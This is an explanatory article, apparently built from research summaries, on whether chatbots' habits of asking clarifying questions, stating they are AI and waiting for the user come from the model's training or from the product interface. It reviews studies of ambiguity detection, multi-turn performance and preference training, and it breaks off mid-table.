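# Clarifying questions, AI disclaimers and initiative in chatbots: what comes from the model and what from the interface

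## What a chat assistant is made of, and how to tell which part causes a behaviour

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Its core is a language model, a trained network that continues whatever text it receives. The developer wraps the model in an interface made up of hidden instructions, markers that separate speakers' turns, search and other tools, and the screen. Assistants often guess at the meaning of a vague request where a person would ask. They also remind users that they are talking to an AI language model, and they wait for the user to speak first. Each of these habits could come from the model or from the interface, and users can't tell which from what appears on the screen.

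In 2024 a user of an online discussion forum ran a small test of whether chatbots ask clarifying questions. The prompt was "When was Rosberg's first Grand Prix?", which has two right answers because Keke Rosberg and his son Nico both raced in Formula One. None of the four chatbots asked which Rosberg the user meant. GPT-4o mini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI all assumed it was Nico and gave the 2006 Bahrain Grand Prix, although Meta AI also mentioned his father as a fellow champion. Claude Haiku 3 came closest to asking. It apologised for having no information on Nico's debut, noted that several drivers had shared the name, and said it would need more details. Copilot ended by asking whether the user wanted to know anything else about Nico's career or Formula One, but this was a closing offer of more work rather than a request for information that would change the answer.

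Most complaints are about too few clarifying questions. One user, in the forum thread *Getting ChatGPT (or other LLMs) to ask questions*, wrote that ChatGPT "basically never asks a question". Another, in *I'm tired of having to turn every message into a prompt*, described trying to predict every possible misreading before pressing Send, and would have preferred a brief question. Test results support these complaints, at least for models up to early 2025. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models and found that even those that asked most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Some people complain of too many questions instead. Tom's Guide has published advice on stopping ChatGPT's questions, though it is mostly about the offers ChatGPT makes at the end of a reply. One programmer who had told a model to ask more questions found it annoying after a while.

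### The path of one message

Suppose someone types the Rosberg question into a consumer product. Before passing the question to the model, the product puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user doesn't normally see. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of a large collection of system prompts, reports that they set the assistant's identity, tools, output format, rules for refusing, and various legal and safety rules. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the Claude apps place one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply up-to-date information and partly to encourage certain behaviours. A single line in such a prompt about when to ask questions could decide how the assistant handles the Rosberg question. Users who can't see that line may well attribute the result to the model, a mistake that *Who Controls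 the Conversation?* (2026) warns about.

The product now holds a list of messages, but the model needs one continuous stretch of text. A chat template converts the list into that text and adds markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the assistant's reply each begin. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, a model trained for chat still only continues a sequence. The markers vary between models, even between two assistants built on the same underlying network. The last marker matters most because it opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message. With the Rosberg question, the model could add a second question in the user's voice, about which team Rosberg drove for.

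Templates can also add their own text. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) points out that the template for Qwen-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, inserts a default system prompt giving the model's name and maker. OpenAI's sample conversation for the format used by its open-weight gpt-oss models begins with a system message, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and puts the developer's instructions in a separate message below it. This makes AI disclaimers (statements by an assistant that it is an AI) harder to trace, because a developer who writes nothing about identity can still send the model a sentence about it.

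Then the product calls the model, which produces the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time until it produces a marker that ends the turn. Nothing in this loop favours answers over questions, so the loop isn't what keeps the model from asking one. "Do you mean Keke or Nico?" followed by the end marker is a good, short reply.

Finally, the product displays the reply and waits. The model doesn't run again until something calls it, which in an ordinary chat window is the user's next message. Real products also add web search, stored memories of earlier chats, or a router that picks one of several models, and each addition could be the cause of a behaviour.

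### Two stages of training

The model's part in a behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first, pre-training, as feeding the network massive amounts of varied data. This produces a base model, which has learned to continue text and has no particular tendency to help anyone. In *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, a small base model from the Ministral family treats an instruction as a passage to complete. Given the Rosberg question, a base model might answer it, or might continue with nine more questions to form a quiz.

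Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example dialogues, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good outputs. The rewards may come from human preferences or from automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics. According to one popular explanation, assistants fail to ask clarifying questions because developers reward single replies rather than whole conversations during post-training.

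A developer that has every intermediate version of a model can trace a habit to the training stage that introduced it. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic-centred model whose post-training had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning taught the desired behaviour but also left the model prone to repetition loops. A short second step, based on preferences between alternative tokens, cut the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks came last. The developers could trace the looping to the first step, and it had nothing to do with any system prompt or screen design. Outsiders can almost never trace ChatGPT's habits this way.

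The line between the training stages has blurred, though. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which gives a recipe for preparing a model to act as an agent before post-training starts, says that frontier models now include a "midtraining" stage between pre-training and post-training. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, counts midtraining as part of pre-training. A model that one team labels "base" may therefore have already seen a good deal of assistant-like material.

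### What "limit" can mean

People who say that a chatbot "can't" ask questions, or "can't" start a conversation, may have any of three things in mind.

The model may lack the ability. Its weights may contain no information about a second Rosberg, or it may be unable to recognise that the name is ambiguous even when asked directly. The forum replies are evidence against this for Meta AI, which mentioned Keke, and Claude, which noted the shared name.

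Or the model is able to ask a clarifying question but answers by default. Researchers who evaluate AI systems draw the same distinction between capability and propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system can do and what it tends to do. One good clarifying question, under any prompt, shows that the model has the capability, but finding its propensity means measuring how often it asks across many ordinary requests with no special prompting. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that more of a capability is better, while too much of a propensity can do as much harm as too little. That seems right for clarifying questions, and it would explain how both sets of complaints can be fair.

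The product may also leave no opportunity for the behaviour. A model cannot send the first message if the product doesn't run it until the user writes, whatever its weights are. Similarly, a clarifying question is pointless on a search page that prints one answer and has no box for a reply. Finding such limits requires examining the product, because probing the model will not reveal them.

These can overlap. A disposition in particular may come from the weights alone or from the weights together with a system prompt, and it takes a comparison to tell which.

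### The four-way comparison

The forum test collected one reply from each of four systems. Replies vary between attempts, and the systems differed in both model and interface, so we can't tell from the result which part was responsible. A better design keeps the model fixed, repeats the same questions many times, and changes what surrounds it. Part of this is possible through the API, which lets developers call a model from their own programs without the consumer product.

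| Condition | What shapes the reply | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same model in the product | Weights, chat template, system prompt, tools, everything else | The habit as users meet it |
| By API, no system prompt | Weights and chat template | If the habit persists, it doesn't need the product |
| By API, with the product's system prompt | Weights, chat template and system prompt | A change from the API without a prompt is the prompt's effect; any remaining gap from the product points to the rest of the interface |
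| Base model of the same family | Weights before post-training | A difference from the API without a prompt points to post-training |

Qwen-2.5's template stated who had made the model. Qwen-3's template dropped the statement, but Hugging Face found that Qwen-3 could still name its creator when asked, so its weights are enough to produce this behaviour. This doesn't establish that Qwen-2.5 needed the statement, since a behaviour can have two causes that are each sufficient, and removing one would then make no visible difference.

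The system prompt seems to explain part of how assistants handle clarifying questions, but not all of it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored nine models on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, first with no system prompt and then with three different ones. The prompts changed the overall scores and reordered the models in the middle of the table. The gap between the leading models and the rest remained, so some of the difference between assistants evidently comes from the weights.

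*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models translate Chinese phrases with two readings, such as one that can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". A base version of Qwen2.5 split its translations almost evenly between the readings. After instruction tuning, most models strongly favoured one. Post-training may have removed some awareness of ambiguity, but the base model's even split appears only across many samples. Each of its translations still gives only one reading and doesn't include a clarifying question. Similarly, a base model given the Rosberg question a hundred times might answer Keke in some samples and Nico in others, but that doesn't help a person who asks once.

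Outsiders can seldom run all four conditions on a closed model. In the best attempt so far, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the chat product and the API, submitting each pair within seconds. They switched off memory but could not always switch off tools. The systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with the narrator of a dispute even after the story flips. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher on that test through the API than in the app.

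Wang and colleagues then added system prompts to the API calls. For the five models with available prompts, the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts did make the API's answers less consistent from one run to the next, bringing them close to the product's level. This doesn't rule out the system prompt as a cause of the accuracy gap, because the prompts were publicly circulated copies that may have been incomplete or out of date. The team also couldn't confirm that the product and the API were running the same version of the model, so some of the gap may come from a difference in weights. Their benchmarks don't measure clarifying questions, AI disclaimers or initiative, so only the warning about method carries over to those habits.

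A model's name is not a reliable guide to which version is running. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using another model to play a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions. OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions they used as a way to test the models in the chat product, yet ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often in the product as through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the product behaved somewhat worse than the API. In August 2025 the ChatGPT-5 API showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October the ratio had reversed. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations, but an outsider who tested the product in August and the API in October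 could easily have mistaken an update for an effect of the interface.

The direction of such gaps is hard to guess in advance. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models scored lower for hostility on psychological questionnaires through the API than in their chat interfaces, although one might expect the consumer product to be tamer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice from ChatGPT and Gemini, reports its results as differences between two set-ups, without claiming that the access method caused them.

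The remaining conditions also have obstacles. Anthropic is unusually open about system prompts, but for its current models it publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off. The "no system prompt" condition may still include hidden text, which some providers add even to API calls. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) notes that researchers often have no access to base models.

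Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid most of these problems. Developers often release the base models too, anyone can read the chat template, and the downloaded weights don't change. The clearest evidence about where a habit comes from therefore tends to be about models that fewer people use, and applying it to ChatGPT or Claude requires a further inference.

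## Can models tell when a question is worth asking?

A chatbot that seldom asks questions may be right not to, because the user has to read each question, type a reply and wait. A question is worth asking only when the reply is expected to improve the answer enough to justify that effort and delay.

### What a question costs and what it buys

Suppose that 70% of the people who type the Rosberg question mean Nico and 30% mean Keke. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an extra turn subtracts c from the score. A chatbot that assumes Nico scores 0.7 on average, while one that asks "Keke or Nico?" and then answers correctly scores 1 − c. Asking therefore scores higher when c is below 0.3, which is true for a patient user (c = 0.05) but not for one in a great hurry (c = 0.4).

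The break-even value of c, the penalty for asking, depends on the request and on what the model knows. If 99% of people meant Nico, it would drop to 0.01. If instead a wrong answer did harm and scored −1, guessing would average only 0.4, and asking would score higher whenever c was below 0.6. If the model would get Keke's debut right only half the time, asking would score 0.85 − c, and the break-even value would halve to 0.15.

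A third choice is to answer both readings at once. This scores 1 − d, where d is the penalty for making the user read extra text. For the Rosberg question, d is a few seconds, surely less than the penalty for another turn, so the best reply is probably one sentence with both debuts. None of the four chatbots in the forum test gave that reply. The option gets worse as the number of readings grows, because the user would have to read, for example, twelve versions of a business plan.

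A model can only estimate these quantities, and a question burdens some people more than others. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Me Clarify* that a description one user finds ambiguous may be clear to another. To ask well, a model has to detect that information is missing, judge whether it matters, choose a question that will elicit it, and use the reply. Researchers have measured each of these skills, mostly in separate experiments.

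### Noticing the gap

A model might detect that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for internal signals of ambiguity in three small open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Google. They used pairs of questions such as "Who was the president in 1989?" and the same question with "in Russia" added. For each question, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, before it began its reply. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to tell the ambiguous questions from the clear ones using only those numbers. On new questions, the probes were right 91% to 97% of the time. Probes that used a single neuron in the Mistral and Google models, or three in Meta's Llama, did nearly as well.

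However, the probe may have been detecting added details rather than clarity itself, because the clear version of a question often contained an extra place, date or qualifier. The signal was already strong within the first five layers of each network, which would fit a surface cue in the text. As a check, the team ran the three-neuron and one-neuron probes on 1,000 ordinary trivia questions, and the probes classed about 89% to 98% of the questions as clear. This is some evidence that the probes detect clarity, but trivia questions also tend to be full of names and dates.

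The team also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. For 500 ambiguous questions that a model had answered directly, they pushed its activations towards the pattern found when it had declined to answer. Altering three neurons in Llama stopped it from answering about half of the questions. Altering one neuron in each of the other models stopped them from answering between 12% and 24%, and altering every neuron in the layer stopped 54% to 93% of answers across the three models. "Declined to answer" includes refusals as well as clarifying questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have asked anything useful. It does suggest that they carry a usable sign of ambiguity that they usually don't mention, which would fit the rate of about 5% that Su and Cardie found.

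Researchers can also look for ambiguity from outside, by checking whether different models give different answers. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, send one request to several models, group the answers by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups:

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers agree, E is zero. A 70/30 split gives 0.61 with natural logarithms. This measure can miss ambiguity. In the forum test, all three chatbots that named a race in response to the Rosberg question named the same one, so their entropy is zero although the question is plainly ambiguous. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues have another model check the request itself for missing information, and a further model settle disagreements. They also apply one entropy cut-off to all their datasets, which doesn't account for differences in how burdensome a question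 is.

### Judging whether the gap matters

Many ambiguous requests have one obvious reading. "She's from Boston", an example from *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025), hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. Zhang and Choi tested whether systems could tell which requests were worth clarifying. Each system ranked a set of requests by how much clarification should help, and could then clarify only the top 10%, 20% or 30%. To keep badly worded questions from affecting the result, a separate model was given the possible readings and wrote both the clarifying questions and the users' replies. Clarifying a random 10% of the requests would capture, on average, 10% of the available benefit.

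Clarifying every trivia question moderately improved GPT-3's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8% when the researchers used the sense people had most likely intended, and from 22.7% to 40.8% when they gave every possible reading equal weight. The first gain was smaller because the model's guess often matched the common reading.

The systems were poor at identifying which requests would benefit from clarification. One method asked the model "Is a follow-up question needed here?" and ranked the requests by the probability of a "No". The ranking's AUROC is the chance that a request clarification would help ranks above one it wouldn't, so a random ranking scores 0.5. Across six combinations of model and task, the method scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and it was below 0.5 in three of them. It did better on some of the fixed budgets, but not reliably.

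Zhang and Choi's own method has the model write a clarifying question, invent ten users' replies and measure how much the replies vary. In the paper's example, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", four of the five invented users wanted the number of awards she won and one wanted her nominations. By the earlier arithmetic, asking would be worthwhile only if the penalty for an extra turn were below 0.2, and real users would probably favour the first reading even more. In its best result, with GPT-3 on trivia, the method scored 0.63 and achieved 49% of the benefit with 30% of the questions. A simpler method, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree, achieved just as much.

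The study used GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and newer models may be better at choosing when to ask. The design is still useful because it holds the number of questions fixed, so any difference between systems comes from where they ask them.

### Choosing the question

In *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) required the tested model to ask a clarifying question and measured how much the answer helped. They took trivia questions that depend on two or three facts and deleted one fact. The tested model read what was left and wrote one clarifying question. A second model replied with the best-matching fact from a list of about forty, and a third tried the trivia question again with that fact added. Deleting the original fact lowers the score, and recovery is the share of that loss regained by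 adding the new fact.

One of the researchers wrote clarifying questions for 400 of the items, and these recovered 84.4% of the lost score. GPT-4o's questions recovered 46.2% on the same items, about 55% as much. The paper's headline figure is 48%, apparently because it compares GPT-4o's result on the full set of 7,404 items with the human result on the 400. The gap is large by either figure, but the comparison uses only one person, who knew the task well, and a model from 2024. Llama 3 8B's questions recovered 11.8%, less than the 29.6% recovered by a dummy program that repeated the trivia question.

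One of the mistakes was on an item that included the fact that Roger Egeberg had held office in the Nixon administration. The question was in which years that president had served. GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under, which was already in the text, while the researcher asked when Nixon was president. Both would score the same in a simple count of clarifying questions, but GPT-4o's would take up one of the user's turns without adding any information.

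### Using the reply

The Rosberg calculation assumed that the model always uses the reply correctly. If the model did so only 80% of the time, asking would score 0.8 − c, and the break-even value of c would fall from 0.3 to 0.1.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models combine information that arrives in pieces. They split complete instructions into short fragments. In one example, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. A simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The researchers neither told the models to ask questions nor warned them that more details would follow.

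Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions were split over several turns instead of given all at once. Putting all the fragments into one message as a list preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the loss came from spreading them over several turns. The models could often still do the work, but much less reliably. Their best runs were only 16% worse, while the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

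Early guesses seem to be part of the problem. On the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This doesn't prove that guessing early lowers scores, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early on problems they would have got wrong anyway.

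A second comparison leaves less room for other explanations. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that restated every fragment, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same fragments in a new conversation. In both cases the model had all the information in one message, and the main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's failed attempts. Asking a clarifying question before attempting an answer would at least avoid adding a wrong answer to the conversation.

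Newer models also have this problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the tasks, with the fragments in a more natural order. Scores fell from 92.7 to 48.5 for GPT-5.2 and from 94.7 to 60.8 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2.

They disagree about the cause, though, and see early guessing as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. In their view, models fail because they misinterpret users, not because they can't do the task. They added a "mediator", a model that rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request before the assistant answers. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 and DeepSeek's to 81.9.

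Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models alone can't close the gap, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That is true of the first few turns, when a model could ask for it. But by the last turn the user has supplied every fragment, and the mediator's success shows that a model can put them together. Misreading the user also doesn't seem to account for the whole loss. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conversations in which the user revises or withdraws earlier requests. The models did better when given a correct statement of what the user finally wanted, but not as well as when the whole task came in a single message.

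### Scoring the whole conversation

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tested these skills together. Each item in their benchmark, RegretBench, is an ambiguous request with a hidden list of possible meanings. The software picks one meaning at random as the user's, and GPT-5 Nano plays the user. The tested model can ask up to five questions before it answers. Its reward for the conversation is

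R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the final answer fits the user's meaning and 0 otherwise. C is a penalty proportional to the number of tokens the assistant writes. P is the sum of other penalties, such as those for asking questions that don't help tell the possible meanings apart, asking questions after the meaning is already clear, and failing to answer before the turns run out.

Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the reward of the model. The planner works directly with the list of meanings and the questions that distinguish them, while the model has only the conversation. Because some requests benefit more from clarification than others, the researchers also report a normalised version:

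normalised regret = (planner's reward − model's reward) / (planner's reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

A model scores 0 if it matches the planner and 1 if it does no better than answering at once. A score above 1 means that its conversations were worse than not asking.

The team tested 13 models, most of them small or inexpensive versions: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Nemotron 3 Super, K2-V2 and K2Think V2. They ran Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These six results, on factual questions with a cooperative user, cover the range:

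| Model | Found the user's meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

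GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning almost equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions. K2-V2 almost never asked and was usually wrong. K2Think V2 lost points both for asking too much and for wordiness, and its penalty for tokens alone was more than four times the value of a correct answer.

Most of the models asked about one question per conversation, far more than Su and Cardie's results would suggest, possibly because of the set-up. In the sample replies that Ta and colleagues print, the model has to label each reply "ASK" or "ANSWER", which is a reminder that asking is possible.

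The choice of requests also favours asking. RegretBench excludes requests with one dominant reading, such as "What is Neymar known for?", and keeps those like "What did Bernoulli discover?", where several members of a famous family are plausible. The remaining meanings are equally likely, so an immediate guess between two is right half the time, and a short question is nearly always worth asking. RegretBench is therefore a good test of whether models ask useful questions and stop in time, but a weak test of whether they avoid pointless ones.

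The researchers then tested Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick with only the prompt changed. One version added a sample dialogue in which the assistant responds to "Where is the City-County Building?" by asking which city the user means. The other added brief guidance on when to ask and when to answer, with good and bad examples.

The guidance worked better, but its effects were small. Normalised regret fell from 0.75 to 0.71 for Qwen and from 0.74 to 0.73 for Llama, while the share of meanings found rose by less than half a percentage point for both. Both models asked slightly fewer questions. With the sample dialogue, Qwen asked fewer still, 0.95 per conversation instead of 1.07, and found the right meaning a little less often. The number of questions printed for Llama with the sample dialogue is identical to Qwen's original figure and is probably a misprint. The paper says such prompts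 can "fundamentally alter" how a model clarifies, which seems too strong for changes this small.

### More questions or better timing

Telling a chatbot to ask more questions makes it readier to ask, but doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing when. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 20 would each gain 0.3 from a clarifying question, the other 80 would gain nothing, and every question asked subtracts 0.1. A model that asks about five requests at random will, on average, pick one that needs a question, for a net loss of 0.2. If a new prompt makes it ask about 50, still at random, ten of the questions help and the net loss grows to 2. A model that asked about exactly the right 20 would gain 4. With these numbers, at least one question in three has to land on a request that needs it, or the user would be better off with no questions. This may be what happened to the programmer who told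 a model to ask more and then found it annoying.

The experiments give the distinction some support. Zhang and Choi's follow-up prompt often ranked requests no better than chance, and with a ranking that poor, asking about more of the list only gives the user more to answer. In RegretBench's product-search test, Grok 4.1 Fast asked the most questions of three models, 2.87 per conversation, and was the only one with a negative reward. Llama 4 Maverick asked 2.39 and had the highest reward. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking more.

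Prompts may still improve timing. In Ta and colleagues' experiment, the guidance reduced both regret and the number of questions, which is consistent with slightly better choices about when to ask. None of these studies tested one current model by prompting it to ask more and checking which requests led to the extra questions. That test would need clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, including the Neymar question that RegretBench left out.

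## How training makes models ask less, or more

Models often contain a usable signal that a request is ambiguous but answer without asking for clarification. Many researchers blame post-training, particularly the practice of judging one reply at a time. Some direct evidence supports this, but comparisons of models before and after post-training show that post-training can make them ask more questions as well as fewer.

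### Judging a question before anyone answers it

To create a preference label, a labeller reads a conversation that ends with a user's message, compares two possible replies and marks the better one. Some developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores the assistant's new replies during training. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the labels to make preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so. Under either method, a type of reply that labellers repeatedly reject becomes rarer.

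Suppose ten labellers compare two replies to the Rosberg question, with seven of them thinking of Nico and three of Keke. Reply A gives Nico's debut, and reply B asks which Rosberg they mean. The seven choose A because it correctly answers their question and B doesn't answer it. The other three choose B because A is about the wrong driver. A wins by seven votes to three, so training on these votes teaches the model to guess instead of asking.

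The labellers could instead judge the same two replies after responding to B and reading what the model says next. If the model knows both debuts, B leads all ten labellers to the right answer, while A does so for only seven. Measured by the share of people who get what they wanted, B scores 1.0 and A scores 0.7. Researchers call labels given before this extra exchange single-turn and labels given after it double-turn.

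The result also depends on how the judgements are added up. The seven who meant Nico get the right answer from either reply, and if they prefer the quicker one, A still wins a simple vote. B wins only if the score counts how many people each reply served.

Real labellers probably penalise clarifying questions more than this example suggests, because they often didn't write the request. A labeller who had never heard of Keke Rosberg would see a correct answer next to a pointless question. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjecture that chatbots guess because labellers can't reliably tell what the user wanted, and may like long replies that cover every possibility more than users do.

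Their experiments show the ranking reversing. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four requirements, mentioned only some of them, and revealed the rest if GPT-4 asked. The score was the share of requirements that the recommended films met. A first reply that only asked questions scored zero because it recommended nothing, so a labeller who read no further would have ranked it last. One turn later, the conversations that had begun with a few questions did much better, especially when the user had started with one requirement or none.

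Herlihy and colleagues also ran a classifier over 600 real queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats. It flagged more than 23% as missing something essential, and GPT-4's most common response to such queries was to answer directly. The study shows that this habit can hurt the user, but finding its cause requires looking at training.

### Following one model through training

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used real conversations in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a charitable donation. At each of that person's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. A classifier identified clarifying questions, follow-up questions (which ask for more about something already understood) and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying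 questions in the support and charity conversations. In the English lessons, 0.57% of its messages were clarifying questions, compared with 3.77% of the teachers'.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, the team repeated the training recipe of Zephyr, an open assistant built on the Mistral 7B base model. They tested ten versions saved during supervised fine-tuning and ten saved during DPO on the support conversations. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on how well the model's questions and acknowledgements matched the human supporters'. During DPO the match got steadily worse. The correlation between this match and the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

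These correlations show whether the model asked where the human had asked, not whether it asked less often. When the team compared Mistral after each stage, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The rerun is therefore good evidence that preference training made the model worse at placing its questions, but weak evidence about how many clarifying questions it asked.

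The preference data supports the usual explanation more directly. In UltraFeedback, the collection used for the DPO stage, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, against 18.35% of the rejected ones. The count includes every kind of question, so it can't show whether useful clarifying questions in particular make a reply less likely to be preferred. A language model labelled UltraFeedback, so the bias can arise without impatient human labellers.

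Shaikh and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. One was trained with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

| Source of the messages | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.87% | 3.05% |
| Llama 7B, base | 15.59% | 3.01% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.21% | 2.24% |
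| After fine-tuning and DPO | 11.21% | 2.11% |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 12.12% | 2.58% |

Follow-up questions became rarer at the preference stage, as the usual explanation predicts. Most of the drop in clarifying questions came earlier, during fine-tuning, and the PPO model asked slightly more of them than the fine-tuned one. I would not conclude much from either change, because the test covered 100 conversations of about 22 messages each, so one percentage point is about eleven of the supporter's messages. The base model asked clarifying questions about as often as people did, though seldom at the same points.

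### Base models against their tuned versions

For a broader comparison, *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (Jung, Mun and colleagues, 2025) used 3,564 posts and 38,205 human comments from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for everyday questions. Several commenters had replied with questions in half of the posts, and none had in the other half. The team gave the posts to six families of models, including versions from before and after post-training for three of them. OpenAI's o3 model then sorted the questions in the replies by purpose, such as requesting information, seeking confirmation, making an offer or expressing an opinion.

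| Type of question | OLMo-2 13B | Qwen-3 30B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information or confirmation | Base asked more | Base asked more | Tuned asked more |
| Rhetorical questions | No significant difference | Tuned asked more | Tuned asked more |
| Suggestions, offers and requests | Base asked more | Tuned asked more | Tuned asked more |

Post-training reduced most types of question in OLMo-2, increased all of them in Llama 4, and replaced some types with others in Qwen-3. Part of the drop in some types in Qwen-3 may come from the scoring. When a reply contains several questions, each counts as a fraction of a question, so adding a rhetorical question lowers the weight of a request for information in the same reply.

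The study is weaker evidence about clarifying questions than it might appear from the table. A request for information doesn't always seek clarification, and one of the posts, about why people eat from the container when they could use a plate, is already clear. In a sample of the requests that Jung and colleagues read, people's were typically short and stood alone. The models often put theirs inside or at the end of a long answer and reused a few templates, such as "Would you like to know more about...?" and "Do any of these perspectives resonate with you?" Some of Llama 4's increase could therefore be closing offers, which don't change the answer above them.

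The base models may not be a clean baseline either. In one printed sample, a reply labelled only "OLMO", apparently from the base version, begins with the word "Assistant", lists four reasons for eating from the container and ends by asking whether any of them resonate. That model's midtraining data probably included chatbot text.

The team also tried three prompts: an invitation to ask questions if necessary, a list of question types, and an instruction to write like a Reddit user. None of them brought every model closer to the human mix of question types. The invitation produced far too many requests for information, in the worst case 85.1 percentage points above the human level. The Reddit instruction produced too many rhetorical questions. The list helped DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo-2 considerably, but GPT-4o and Llama 4, which had started closer to the human mix, did substantially worse when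 prompted.

A more defensible claim is that post-training teaches a model whatever question-asking habits its examples and labels reward. If so, different labels should produce different habits, and several teams have tested this.

### Waiting one turn before judging

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) trained small models with double-turn labels, which rate a clarifying question by the answer the model gives after the user replies. They used trivia questions to which human annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered. The software ranked each question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer ranked higher, so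 training did not reward the model for asking when the request was already clear.

In their first experiment, the models always asked a question, and only the method of ranking the questions differed. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the correctness and completeness of the final answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
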